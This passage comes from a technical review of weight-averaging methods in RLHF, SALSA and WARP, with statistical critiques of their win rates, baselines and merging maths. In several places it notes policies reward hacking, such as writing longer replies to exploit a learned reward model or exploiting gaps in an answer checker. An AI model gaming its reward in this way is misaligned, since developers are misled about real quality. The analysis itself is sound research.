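Under the ordinary loss, the policy starts at its reference, so the penalty is zero at first and pulls the policy back only after it has moved. A SALSA policy starts some distance from its reference, so the penalty pulls it towards the soup from the first step, whatever the reward. Replacing π_ref with π_soup in the formula for the optimal policy also shifts that policy towards replies that are more likely under the soup than under π_ref.

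Chegini and colleagues argue that this lets the policy explore a broader and more promising region. They tested whether the soup lies in a more promising region. The broader exploration is harder to credit to the soup, because the coefficient β controls how far a policy may move from any reference. They set β to 0.2 at the start of PPO training and to 0.01 for SALSA, so SALSA's penalty was 20 times weaker.

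A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, an approximation that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses. Suppose the reward rises by g for each unit moved in some direction, and the penalty at distance d is ½βF·d², where F measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The best distance from the reference is then

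d = g / (βF)

As an invented example, suppose the two SFT models are one unit apart and g/F is 0.02. The policy should then stop 0.1 units from its reference at β = 0.2 and 2 units from it at β = 0.01, although the approximation would probably fail at 2 units. Replacing π_ref with the soup moves the reference by only half a unit, so a 20-fold change in β can easily affect the policy more than the change of reference does.

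### Rewards between the fine-tuned models

To test whether the soup lies in a region of weight space with higher reward, Chegini and colleagues measured rewards before any reinforcement learning. They sampled models along the straight line between the weights of two SFT versions of Llama2-7B, and used a reward model to score each one's replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-round questions. The mean reward rose towards the midpoint and fell beyond it. Two SFT versions of Gemma-7B gave the same pattern.

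They then trained a third SFT version of Llama2-7B and mapped the reward on the plane through all three. Each point on this plane is a mixture of the three models, in shares that sum to 1. The shares are all positive inside the triangle with the three models at its corners, and at least one is negative outside it. The reward rose from the corners towards the midpoints of the sides and was highest near the centre, while mixtures outside the triangle scored lower.

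This is more than linear mode connectivity requires, since a flat line would have been enough. It also agrees with what Wortsman and colleagues found for the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers. However, the scores come from a learned reward model, and a higher score need not mean a better reply. The maps also describe the untrained mixtures, so they support using the soup as a policy at least as directly as using it as a reference.

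### The win rates over PPO

Chegini and colleagues trained policies from Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. They compared the SALSA and PPO versions on three sets of prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The sets were MT-Bench, Arena-Hard (500 technical problems) and about 2,000 test prompts from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the preference data for training.

The judge could declare a tie, and the published win rate counts each tie as half a win. Ties made up between 46% and 84% of the comparisons, which changes the statistics. For N independent comparisons between equally good models, of which a share s has a winner, the standard error of the win rate is

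½ · √(s/N)

Without ties, the formula gives an error of 4.0 percentage points for 160 comparisons and 2.2 for 500. If 69% of the comparisons are ties, the error for 160 comparisons drops to 2.2 points. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the formula to the published counts.

| Prompts | Model | SALSA wins | PPO wins | Ties | SALSA win rate | Standard error (points) | Standard errors above 50% |
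|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Llama2-7B | 29 | 21 | 110 | 52.50% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 30 | 24 | 105 | 51.89% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma-2B | 37 | 14 | 109 | 57.19% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama2-7B | 102 | 62 | 335 | 54.01% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B | 109 | 65 | 326 | 54.40% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Gemma-2B | 154 | 117 | 229 | 53.70% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
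| UltraFeedback | Llama2-7B | 477 | 447 | 1,075 | 50.75% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 497 | 401 | 1,102 | 52.40% | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2B | 174 | 147 | 1,660 | 50.68% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Five of the nine results are more than two standard errors above 50%, and four are more than three. The formula without ties would have put only one result more than two standard errors above 50%, so the evidence is better than the small margins suggest. However, the strongest MT-Bench result, for Gemma, is less certain than its standard error implies, because its 160 comparisons come from 80 questions with two rounds each, and the rounds are not independent. If the second round added no information, this result would fall from 3.2 standard errors above 50% to 2.3.

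A larger uncertainty is whether new training runs would give the same results. The standard errors do not measure this, only how reliably the judge separated two particular policies. Chegini and colleagues trained two SFT models per base model and do not report any repeated reinforcement-learning runs. All nine results come from three pairs of policies, and if neither method were better, SALSA would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. Swapping the roles of π_ref and π_other would have given a second pair for each base model without any new SFT runs.

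They also chose each method's β by its win rate and do not describe a separate set of prompts for this. If they used the test prompts, the selection would have favoured runs that scored well by chance.

The PPO baseline looks weak as well. In eight of its nine comparisons with the SFT model, PPO's win rate was between 50.1% and 51.9%. (For Mistral on UltraFeedback the paper reports 50.65%, but its counts give 50.13%.) Chegini and colleagues suggest that PPO gained little on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard because these prompts differ from the training data. But PPO also gained less than a percentage point on UltraFeedback with both 7-billion-weight models. Perhaps β = 0.2 kept those policies too close to the SFT model, in which case SALSA beat a method that had hardly changed the model.

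SALSA's average win rate was higher on the two unfamiliar sets of prompts (about 54% on each) than on UltraFeedback (51.3%). This fits the variance argument for averaging, and Chegini and colleagues interpret it as out-of-distribution robustness. None of these tests measures resistance to reward hacking.

### Averaging or a looser penalty

The appendix partly addresses the objection about β. Chegini and colleagues found that PPO trained with β = 0.01 ended up producing gibberish, whereas SALSA achieved its best win rate at that value. A looser penalty alone therefore did not reproduce the gain.

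However, it is hard to see why the soup would prevent this collapse. Suppose the policy almost always writes a string of gibberish that has probability e⁻³⁰⁰ under π_ref. At β = 0.01 the penalty is about 3. To double it, the soup would have to give that string a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which seems unlikely for the average of two similar models. A single PPO run might also collapse for unrelated reasons. The appendix gives no results for β between 0.01 and 0.2, where PPO might have moved further from π_ref without collapsing.

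SALSA also cannot use a strong penalty. With a high β, its replies shrank towards zero length, which Chegini and colleagues call the KL-Hack. The penalty on a reply adds up over its tokens, and a SALSA policy is penalised from the start of training. If π_ref and the soup differ by 0.02 per token, a reply of 500 tokens has a divergence of 10, which lowers the reward by 2 at β = 0.2. The policy can reduce the penalty by moving towards the soup or by writing less. Chegini and colleagues say that an empty reply has zero divergence, but that is true only if the calculation leaves out the token that ends the reply. If that token is counted, a policy that always stops at once is penalised, because the soup rarely does so.

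So the two methods fail at opposite ends of the β range, and the paper doesn't compare them at any β where both work. A better control would be to train policies with each method at many values of β, measure how far each policy moved from π_ref, and compare win rates at equal distances. If SALSA still won, the looser penalty could not explain its advantage.

Two baselines would also help. One is the soup without reinforcement learning, which none of the published win rates covers. Since PPO barely beat SFT, a soup that beat SFT by a few points could account for most of SALSA's advantage. The other is a policy that starts from the soup and also uses it as the reference, which would remove the mismatch between the starting policy and the reference.

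Chegini and colleagues varied the mixing coefficient α with Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, adjusting the penalty for each value. The win rate over PPO peaked at α = ½. With π_other alone as the reference (α = 1), it was 43.07%, so a reference does not help merely by differing from the starting point. They attribute this result to a low-reward region near π_other. But π_other was trained in the same way as π_ref except for the seed, so rewards near π_other should be about the same as those near π_ref, where PPO stays. The mismatch between the starting point and the reference may itself do harm, in which case the soup's better location has to outweigh that harm.

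In another test, with Llama2-7B, the win rate rose with the number of SFT models in the soup. The main experiments used only two to limit computation.

### Two penalties in place of one average

The most informative control replaces the soup with two separate penalties:

−r(x, y) + (β/2) · [ KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π ‖ π_other ) ]

With Mistral-7B, this version won 48.38% of comparisons with PPO on one benchmark and 47.19% on the other. Each rate is about 1.3 standard errors below 50%. The published benchmark labels look swapped, since the row marked Arena-Hard has 160 comparisons and the row marked MT-Bench has 494. Chegini and colleagues conclude that averaging the weights is crucial.

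Later theory makes that conclusion puzzling. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), prove that the average of two KL penalties equals a single penalty towards the geometric mean of the two references, apart from a constant that does not depend on the policy:

½ KL( π ‖ p ) + ½ KL( π ‖ q ) = KL( π ‖ g ) − log Σ √(p·q),  with g = √(p·q) / Σ √(p·q)

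The sums run over all possible replies. The two-penalty version therefore has one averaged reference as well, formed from output probabilities instead of weights.

When two SFT models have similar weights, averaging those weights should give nearly the same policy as taking the normalised geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities. This is because averaging the weights approximately averages the scores from which each model computes its probabilities, and averaging the scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean. For example, if there are only two possible words and the models give one of them 90% and 50%, both methods of averaging the predictions give it 75%.

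Taking the geometric mean over whole replies adds a small penalty at every token where the two SFT models disagree, 0.11 in this example. A policy equal to the soup incurs no penalty under SALSA, whatever the reply length, but under the two-penalty loss it still incurs this one, which grows with longer replies. That could explain part of the gap. The strength of the penalty could also contribute, because Chegini and colleagues do not give the β they used for the two-penalty run. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

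Aminian and colleagues point out that the geometric mean allows only replies that every reference allows. If one SFT model gives a reply a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.001, the geometric mean before normalisation is 0.01. To the extent that the soup behaves like this average, it supports only replies that both SFT models would write, so it is no broader than either, contrary to the claim of a broader region.

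### Other references since SALSA

No independent team appears to have published a replication of SALSA. Aminian and colleagues say it lacks theoretical guarantees. Related experiments suggest that the choice of reference policy can matter, but they do not isolate the effect of weight averaging.

*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), which predates SALSA, first trains a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It then uses that model as the reference for PPO. Replacing this reference with the SFT model lowered the reward by nearly 1.0 and made the method worse than ordinary PPO. A better reference can evidently help without averaging.

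He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the starting model with the current policy. They penalise departure from both, and the same algebra turns the two penalties into one reference,

π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), divided by its sum over all replies

where π_t is the current policy. The reference moves along with training, towards replies with higher rewards. On 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness, two versions of this method beat PPO in 58.5% and 60.4% of comparisons, with a Qwen model as the judge. He and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence, and their method earned more reward for the same divergence, with an advantage that grew at larger divergences. This is the kind of control that SALSA lacks. It also shows that two penalties can beat one, at least when the second reference improves during training.

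*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) reports the least favourable evidence. Wu and Echarghaoui used DPO to train a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights, with seven reference models from five families. On a safety dataset, with five seeds, DPO with six of the seven references, each used alone, predicted human preferences more accurately than every method that combined all seven. On UltraFeedback, with three seeds, only one combined method did better than the single references, and the error bars leave that difference uncertain.

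Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that a reference mainly keeps the policy's language coherent, while the policy learns mostly from the preference data. Their reference models were pre-trained separately and differed in size, so the models' weights could not be averaged directly. Wu and Echarghaoui also measured preference accuracy without judging generated replies. The result does not contradict SALSA, but it gives little reason to expect much from a second reference.

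Other methods average the reference over time. WARP uses a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference, and *EMA Policy Gradient* does the same for more recent reinforcement learning. He and colleagues note that some developers have dropped the reference penalty altogether, for example where a program can check the answers. SALSA does not apply to training without this penalty.

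## Policies trained separately by reinforcement learning, then merged (WARP)

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), a Google DeepMind method from June 2024, averages policies after reinforcement learning, whereas SALSA averages two SFT models and not the finished policy. Ramé and colleagues intended WARP as a companion to WARM, which averages reward models.

WARP is meant to achieve higher reward at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Ramé and colleagues treat this divergence as a sign of how much pre-trained knowledge the policy has forgotten, so they plot reward against it and compare whole curves.

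### One round of WARP

A round starts from a single set of weights, θ_init. In the first round this is the SFT model.

1. Make M copies of θ_init.
2. Train each copy by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, shown in a different order. The reference policy for each copy is a moving average of its own weights.
3. Merge the M trained policies by spherical interpolation, which combines their task vectors without shortening them.
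4. Move the merged model back towards θ_init, so that it keeps only a share η of the change.
5. Use the result as θ_init for the next round.

After the last round, the developer can choose any point on the line between the SFT model and the final merged model, depending on how much KL divergence is acceptable.

All the policies in a round start from the same initialisation. Their training differs only in prompt order and in the random sampling of replies, which Ramé and colleagues found sufficient in practice. The initialisation changes between rounds but always descends from the same SFT model. WARP is thus a repeated soup of policies, and its standard form does not test averaging across different initialisations.

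One side experiment varied the starting point. After the first round, the researchers started two runs from the merged model with η = 0.3 and two from the same model with η = 0.5. Merging all four policies gave better results than merging either pair. This is weak evidence for varying the starting point, because the larger merge took twice the training, and adding members also helped when they all started from the same weights. The two starting points were also very similar, since they lay on one line and differed only in their distance from the SFT model.

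The researchers trained Gemma 7B to be a better conversational assistant using REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE increases a sampled reply's probability more when its reward is higher. A standard run lasted 9,000 steps with 128 replies per step, or about 1.15 million replies. By default, the researchers merged two policies, with β = 0.1 and η = 0.3.

### A reference that follows the policy

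At each training step, the reference weights move slightly towards the current policy:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)·θ_ema + μ·θ, with μ = 0.01

This is an exponential moving average (EMA). The share of the SFT weights in it after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which is 37% after 100 steps and less than 0.005% after 1,000. For most of a 9,000-step run, the reference is therefore mostly an average of the policy's weights from the last hundred steps or so. The penalty limits how fast the policy can move but not how far it eventually moves from the SFT model. Ramé and colleagues describe this as an automatic loosening of the constraint.

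WARP compares the moving reference with a fixed SFT reference at several penalty strengths (β). Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, mostly through reward hacking, and the run was stopped after about 1,000 steps, when the KL divergence reached 200. At β = 0.1, the penalty was so strong that the reward levelled off near −0.62. At β = 0.01, the policy did as well as the one with the moving reference while the KL divergence was low, but its reward levelled off near −0.46, while the policy with the moving reference went on to higher rewards.

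If the scores follow the usual preference formula, the 0.16 gap between the two fixed-reference runs means the higher-scoring reply would win about 54% of the time.

In the runs with a fixed reference, the moving averages earned at least as much reward as the policies they followed, at the same KL divergence. A moving reference may therefore help both by loosening the constraint and by pulling the policy towards a slightly better model.

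### Linear and spherical merging

Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the task vectors of two policies, measured from θ_init, and let λ be the share of the second policy. The ordinary linear merge is

θ_lin = θ_init + (1−λ)·δ₁ + λ·δ₂

Spherical linear interpolation, known as SLERP, replaces the two shares with ratios of sines:

θ_slerp = θ_init + [ sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω ]·δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ]·δ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the task vectors. WARP applies the formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, and each layer has its own angle.

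With task vectors δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), which are at right angles, and λ = ½, the linear merge gives the task vector (0.5, 0.5). This lies on the chord between the two points, and its length is √0.5, or 0.71. The spherical merge follows the arc between them. Both of its coefficients are sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, so its task vector is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

Linearly averaging two task vectors of length l, separated by an angle Ω, gives a task vector of length l·cos(Ω/2). The mean of M task vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, has length 1/√M, so averaging five such policies leaves about 45% of the original length. This shrinkage matters more for reinforcement learning than for supervised training. Ramé and colleagues found angles close to 90° between their policies' task vectors, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to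 80°, at which a linear merge of two models keeps 94% to 77% of the length.

They suspect that the angles are wider because each policy learns from its own replies, while supervised models all imitate the same examples. But wide angles do not prove that the policies learned different skills, because two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are also almost exactly at right angles. Much of the difference could therefore be noise.

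Spherical interpolation has to be applied to the task vectors, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the full weights of the trained policies point in almost the same direction. If the weights have length 100 and the task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the angle between the full weights is only 0.8°. An arc that short is almost straight, and spherical interpolation of the full weights did behave like a linear merge.

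To merge M policies, where M is more than two, WARP merges the first two, merges the result with the third at λ = 1/3, and continues until it merges the last at λ = 1/M. If the task vectors are perpendicular, this weights the policies unequally, although the values of λ suggest equal weighting. With five policies, the coefficients are 0.54, 0.54, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31, whereas an equal merge of the same length would give each policy 0.45. The researchers call the procedure "certainly suboptimal" but report that results varied little across five repeated experiments.

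### Why one merge raises reward and the other lowers KL

Ramé and colleagues found that the spherical merge raised the reward above that of both parents and slightly increased the KL divergence, while the linear merge changed the reward less and reduced the KL divergence. A rough calculation reproduces this pattern. We assume that each of M runs increases the reward by G and has a KL divergence of K, and that the task vectors are at right angles. We also assume that small changes affect the reward in proportion to distance and the KL divergence in proportion to distance squared.

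| Merge of M policies | Length of the task vector | Reward gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/√M | G | K/M |
| Spherical, with equal shares | 1 | √M · G | K |

In the table, a linear merge of two policies has the same reward gain as a single run with half the KL divergence, while a spherical merge has the same KL divergence as a single run with 41% more reward gain. The experiments with more policies support the direction of these effects, since adding policies to a linear merge mainly reduced the KL divergence and adding them to a spherical merge mainly raised the reward. The sizes in the table are unreliable because they assume that KL divergence grows with the square of distance, whereas at the distances in these experiments it grew almost in proportion to distance.

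Within each layer, the spherical midpoint of two task vectors is the linear midpoint multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between the vectors. This factor is 1.41 at a right angle, so a developer could get nearly the same model by taking a linear average and extending its task vector by 41%. The researchers tried multiplying the linear average's task vector by up to 2. The extended linear merges matched the spherical ones at low KL divergence but lagged behind them at high reward. For two policies, only chance or differences in Ω between layers could cause that lag.

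The spherical formula also gives a result of the same length however many policies are merged, so one value of η can serve for any M. Model Stock, by contrast, would shrink an average of nearly perpendicular task vectors almost to zero, and it failed in WARP's experiments.

Extending the average can amplify errors learned from the reward model, and the reward curves cannot show this. If two task vectors have equal length and the parts they don't share are unrelated, the cosine between them is the share of their squared length that they have in common. When that share is 5%, a linear merge leaves the common part at its original strength, while a spherical merge makes it 38% stronger. The common part presumably contains most of what the runs consistently learned from their shared reward model, including any consistent error, such as a preference for long replies.

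### Interpolation towards the start

The merged model then moves back towards the weights from which the round started:

θ_η = (1−η)·θ_init + η·θ_slerp

At η = 1 the merged model is unchanged, and at η = 0 it returns to the weights that training started from. The step comes from WiSE-FT, a 2022 method for making fine-tuned image classifiers more robust, and other researchers have used it to reduce the loss of abilities during RLHF. Since it only needs two saved models, a developer can try many values of η without further training.

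Ramé and colleagues give a theoretical argument for it. If the KL divergence is a convex function of η and the reward is a concave one, the model at η = 0.3 has at most 30% of the KL divergence and at least 30% of the reward gain. They derive the convexity by assuming that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, and cite work on the limits of that assumption. They base the concavity on their own measurements. The argument shows that the interpolated models lie above the straight line between the two end points on a plot of reward against KL divergence. It doesn't show that they beat the checkpoints saved during training, which may also lie above that line.

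In the experiments, merged and interpolated policies earned more reward at the same KL divergence than the runs that produced them. Longer training helped even when the goal was a low KL divergence, since a developer could choose a smaller η afterwards. Merging more policies, up to five, also improved results.

As a control, the researchers applied the same interpolation to a single run. A spherical merge keeps the task vector's full length, so the single policy and the merged one moved about equally far from the start at the same η. The single policy gained much less reward, which suggests that the second run contributes something that shortening one task vector does not.

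Averaging four checkpoints from one run, saved after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps, did not improve the results. The researchers conclude that the members must come from separate runs to be diverse enough. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) did find that merging all the earlier checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run produced a stronger model than the latest checkpoint, but on one task (Points24) and without comparing reward and KL divergence in this way.

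The control does not show whether two runs are a better use of computation than one long run. Two runs of 9,000 steps take as much training as one run of 18,000, but the paper includes no run of that length.

Moving a policy's weights towards the start also makes its replies more varied. The researchers sampled pairs of replies from each policy and measured how similar they were, during training and at different values of η. Similarity rose strongly with KL divergence from the SFT model, so policies closer to that model gave more varied replies. This benefit comes from the lower KL divergence, and the experiment does not establish that a merged policy gives more varied replies than a single policy with the same divergence.

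### Five rounds with Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies in each, training each policy for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. They usually started the next round at η = 0.3, which worked better than η = 0.5 for a KL divergence below about 65 and worse above it. Like a small learning rate, a small η gives better results in the end but needs more rounds.

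The curves of reward against KL divergence improved in every round, by smaller amounts towards the end. But the same reward model was used to train the policies and to score them, with no control model like the one in the WARM experiments. The researchers used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger model to check it. They acknowledge that its scores are accurate only near the SFT model and that a policy far from the SFT model can exploit it. The high-reward end of the curves is therefore poor evidence of better replies.

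For a more independent check, the paper compares the policies' answers on held-out prompts with those of three open-weight models from the company Mistral. An answer scored 1.5 if it was judged much better than its rival, 1 if better and 0.5 if slightly better. Ties scored 0, and worse answers received the corresponding negative scores. The judges were probably language models rather than people, because the paper cites a study of language models as judges for this method. The table gives the average scores and the total number of training steps across all runs.

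| Policy | Total steps | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with a moving reference | 9,000 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
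| Gemma 7B 1.1, as released | – | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 7B 1.0, as released | – | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The comparison between the single run and round 1 comes closest to testing merging. Against Mixtral, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.13, equivalent to 12 answers in every 100 changing from a tie to slightly better. Round 3 added another 0.05. By then WARP had used about five times as many training steps as the single run, and nobody knows how a single run of 46,000 steps would have scored. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between rounds may be noise.

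After round 3, the reward at a given KL divergence kept improving, but the preference scores did not. The judges may no longer have been able to distinguish the policies, or the later gains may have come from exploiting the reward model.

The length of the replies gives some support to the second explanation. The policies wrote longer replies as their KL divergence grew, and at the same KL divergence the third round's replies were longer than the first round's. The researchers describe this as a form of reward hacking, since reward models often favour long answers. KL divergence is therefore an incomplete measure of hacking, because two policies equally far from the SFT model can exploit the reward to different degrees. If the judges favoured long answers too, the preference scores would overstate WARP's improvement.

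The researchers partly reduced the length bias by merging policies trained with different rewards. They trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length, so an extra 320 units would cancel a reward gain of 0.16, and merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy also achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than merges of policies trained with the same reward. Both policies started from the same SFT model, so this is further evidence for varying the training rather than the initialisation. It also suggests that when developers know about a flaw in the reward model, they can train at least one policy to avoid it and merge that policy with others.

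### The benchmark scores and their baseline

Ramé and colleagues tested whether WARP preserves general abilities by comparing the policy from round 3 with Gemma 7B 1.1, then Google's latest release of the model, on six benchmarks. The scores are percentages, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
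| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 | +11.2 |
| MBPP | Short programs | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |
| Big-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 53.1 | 58.8 | +5.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 | +5.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 | +3.1 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.4 | 57.6 | +1.2 |

WARP did better on all six benchmarks. The HumanEval gain is five more problems solved out of 164, which could easily be chance, but the GSM8K gain is too large to be chance. The scores show no sign that three rounds of reinforcement learning and merging damaged the model's abilities relative to the released version.

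However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, because Gemma 7B 1.1 had its own post-training and may also differ from WARP in its SFT data, prompts and reward model. A single run with the same SFT model, reward model and total number of steps would have been a better baseline. The paper includes a single run with a moving reference, whose preference scores were almost identical to those of Gemma 7B 1.1. But it doesn't report that run's benchmark scores, which would have shown how much of the 11-point gain on GSM8K was present before any merging.

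The SFT model's scores are missing too, and forgetting during RLHF has to be measured against the model that RLHF started from. If the SFT model had scored 60% on MMLU, the WARP policy would have lost some knowledge despite beating Gemma 7B 1.1. The KL divergence can't replace these scores, because it measures how much the policy's replies to the test prompts have changed, whatever the reason. A change in tone can raise it a great deal while the policy's arithmetic stays intact, and a policy can lose a rarely used skill with hardly any change in its average KL divergence.

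The evidence for WARP is strongest on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, where the single-run control shows that merging helps. The preference scores suggest that some of this improvement is real. The experiments do not test whether merging also protects abilities better than a single run that uses the same amount of compute.

### What laboratories report about their own models

Meta averaged model weights at the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages of Llama 3's post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The averaged models came from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. It chose SFT, rejection sampling (further training on the replies that a reward model scores highest) and DPO because more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

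The averages at the DPO stage are the closest to WARP because they combine policies trained on preferences. But the models in those averages learned from fixed pairs of replies, whereas WARP's policies learn from scores on their own replies. Meta's models also differed in more than prompt order, and differences in data are likely to produce more diversity than differences in order.

Google began merging models at about the same time. A summary of its second generation of open-weight models, *Gemma 2*, lists model merging among the changes from the first generation but gives no details. For the next generation, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that the reinforcement-learning phase used improved versions of WARP, WARM and BOND, the last of which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. Its description of post-training does not explain the improvements or how the merged policies differed.

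Gemma 3 scored much higher than its predecessor. The 27-billion-weight chat model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 1220 to 1338, and its score on MATH rose from 55.6% to 89.0%. These gains can't be credited to merging the policies or to WARM, because so much else in the recipe changed. The published experiments on individual design choices cover topics such as the attention layers, the handling of long texts and the size of the teacher model.

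Several reports from 2026 describe averaging at the end of pre-training instead. The averaged models are successive checkpoints of one run, which are even more alike than WARP's policies. The developers of A.X K2 averaged the last six checkpoints, which were only 25 training steps apart, and gave the later ones more weight. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six, but the passage on merging includes no scores.

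The two reports that do compare merged and unmerged models found small effects. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares merged and unmerged versions of an Nvidia language model throughout pre-training on 25 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the researchers tried averages over three spans of training and took the best, which gives merging a slight advantage in the comparison. The merged model scored higher for much of the run, but its lead shrank during the last 5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate was falling, and the scores were largely the same by the end. Nvidia still chose a merged checkpoint as the final base model.

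*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), by contrast, reports keeping an unmerged checkpoint as the main base model. It tests several averages of late checkpoints, including equal-weight averages and blends of 80% or 90% of the final checkpoint with an earlier one. Some slightly improved German, but with trade-offs elsewhere. The paper concludes that the end of training lies in a stable basin and that merging is not a decisive source of new ability.

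The lack of a large effect at this stage is unsurprising, because a falling learning rate already reduces the random movement between checkpoints and leaves little for averaging to remove. The result is weak evidence about policies from separate reinforcement-learning runs, whose task vectors are almost at right angles. None of these laboratory reports appears to isolate the effect of merging such policies. They show that Meta and Google found averaging worth using, though Google, which adopted WARP, had also developed it.

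*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separately trained policies that did have different initialisations. The developers fine-tuned two SFT variants of one model, one for direct answers and one for longer reasoning, and ran reinforcement learning from each. They did not merge the resulting policies, and the report says the two runs "never share weights". Each run had its own training tasks and led to its own released model, so keeping them separate was a product decision and is not evidence that a merge would have failed.

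## Policies for reasoning, code and robots

When a language model is trained on mathematics or programming, a program can often replace the reward model by checking the final answer or running the submitted code. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, although a policy can still exploit anything the checker fails to test. Several studies have merged policies trained this way. Most use policies that start from identical weights and differ in their reward or training length, and only one study varies the starting weights.

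### Weights that move almost in a straight line

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved checkpoints throughout reinforcement-learning runs with automatically checked rewards and fitted a straight line to each weight as a function of the training step. The R² of each fit is the share of the weight's variation that the line explains, so a weight moving at constant speed scores 1. The 12 settings included models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, three training algorithms, two optimisers, and tasks in mathematics and instruction-following. The median R² lay between 0.73 and 0.87. The log-probabilities that the models assigned to fixed pieces of text changed about as steadily, with medians from 0.73 to 0.84.

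A random walk also fits a line fairly well, so these figures are less striking than they look. If a weight wanders with no preferred direction and has variance 1 by the end of the run, its expected variation around its own mean is 1/6. The best-fitting line accounts for 1/10, or 60% of that variation. A typical single walk scores somewhat lower. Medians above 0.7 therefore indicate a steady drift with considerable wandering around it. A supervised run, included for comparison, had a median of 0.43, but it used a different base model and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the reinforcement-learning runs. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training.

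Prediction is a better test, because the past of a random walk does not reveal where it will go next. Wang and colleagues projected the weights forward from two checkpoints, saved at steps t₀ and t₁:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β · ( W(t₁) − W(t₀) ), with β > 1

In a projection from the initial model and the checkpoint at step 300, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose until the projection reached about step 900 (β = 3) and then fell. Other runs alternated training with projection. A model that alternated 20 training steps with 100 projected ones passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 training steps, whereas ordinary training took 1,100. A run with 800 training steps, which alternated 100 training steps with 100 projected ones, averaged 46.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

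Their explanation is that the reward is noisy. The checker judges only the finished answer, so every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including the mistakes that the model later repaired. Rare patterns get credit and blame more or less at random and cancel out, while patterns common to many correct solutions accumulate. Under the simplifying assumption that the gradients of the log-probabilities barely change during training, Wang and colleagues show that the updates stay close to one fixed direction,

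v = E[ ∇ log π₀(y|x), given that y is correct ]

which is the average gradient of the starting model's own correct solutions. They tested the role of noise by reversing the training signal on randomly chosen tokens in supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, and it fell again when they added too much noise.

The direction v depends only on the starting model, the prompts and the checker, which is a reason to expect separate runs from one starting model to average well. Averaging would keep the drift they share and shrink their independent noise. Different starting weights also change v, and the analysis doesn't bound how much.

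But two training runs can each move in a straight line and still go in different directions. The policies that WARP merges share a starting model, prompts and reward, yet their task vectors were almost at right angles. WARP used a learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether training with a learned reward model is also linear. They also didn't average separate runs. The line between two finished policies crosses a region that neither run visited, so good behaviour along each run doesn't guarantee good behaviour there. Testing this would require measuring the angle between separate runs trained with checked rewards, and the accuracy at the midpoint between them.

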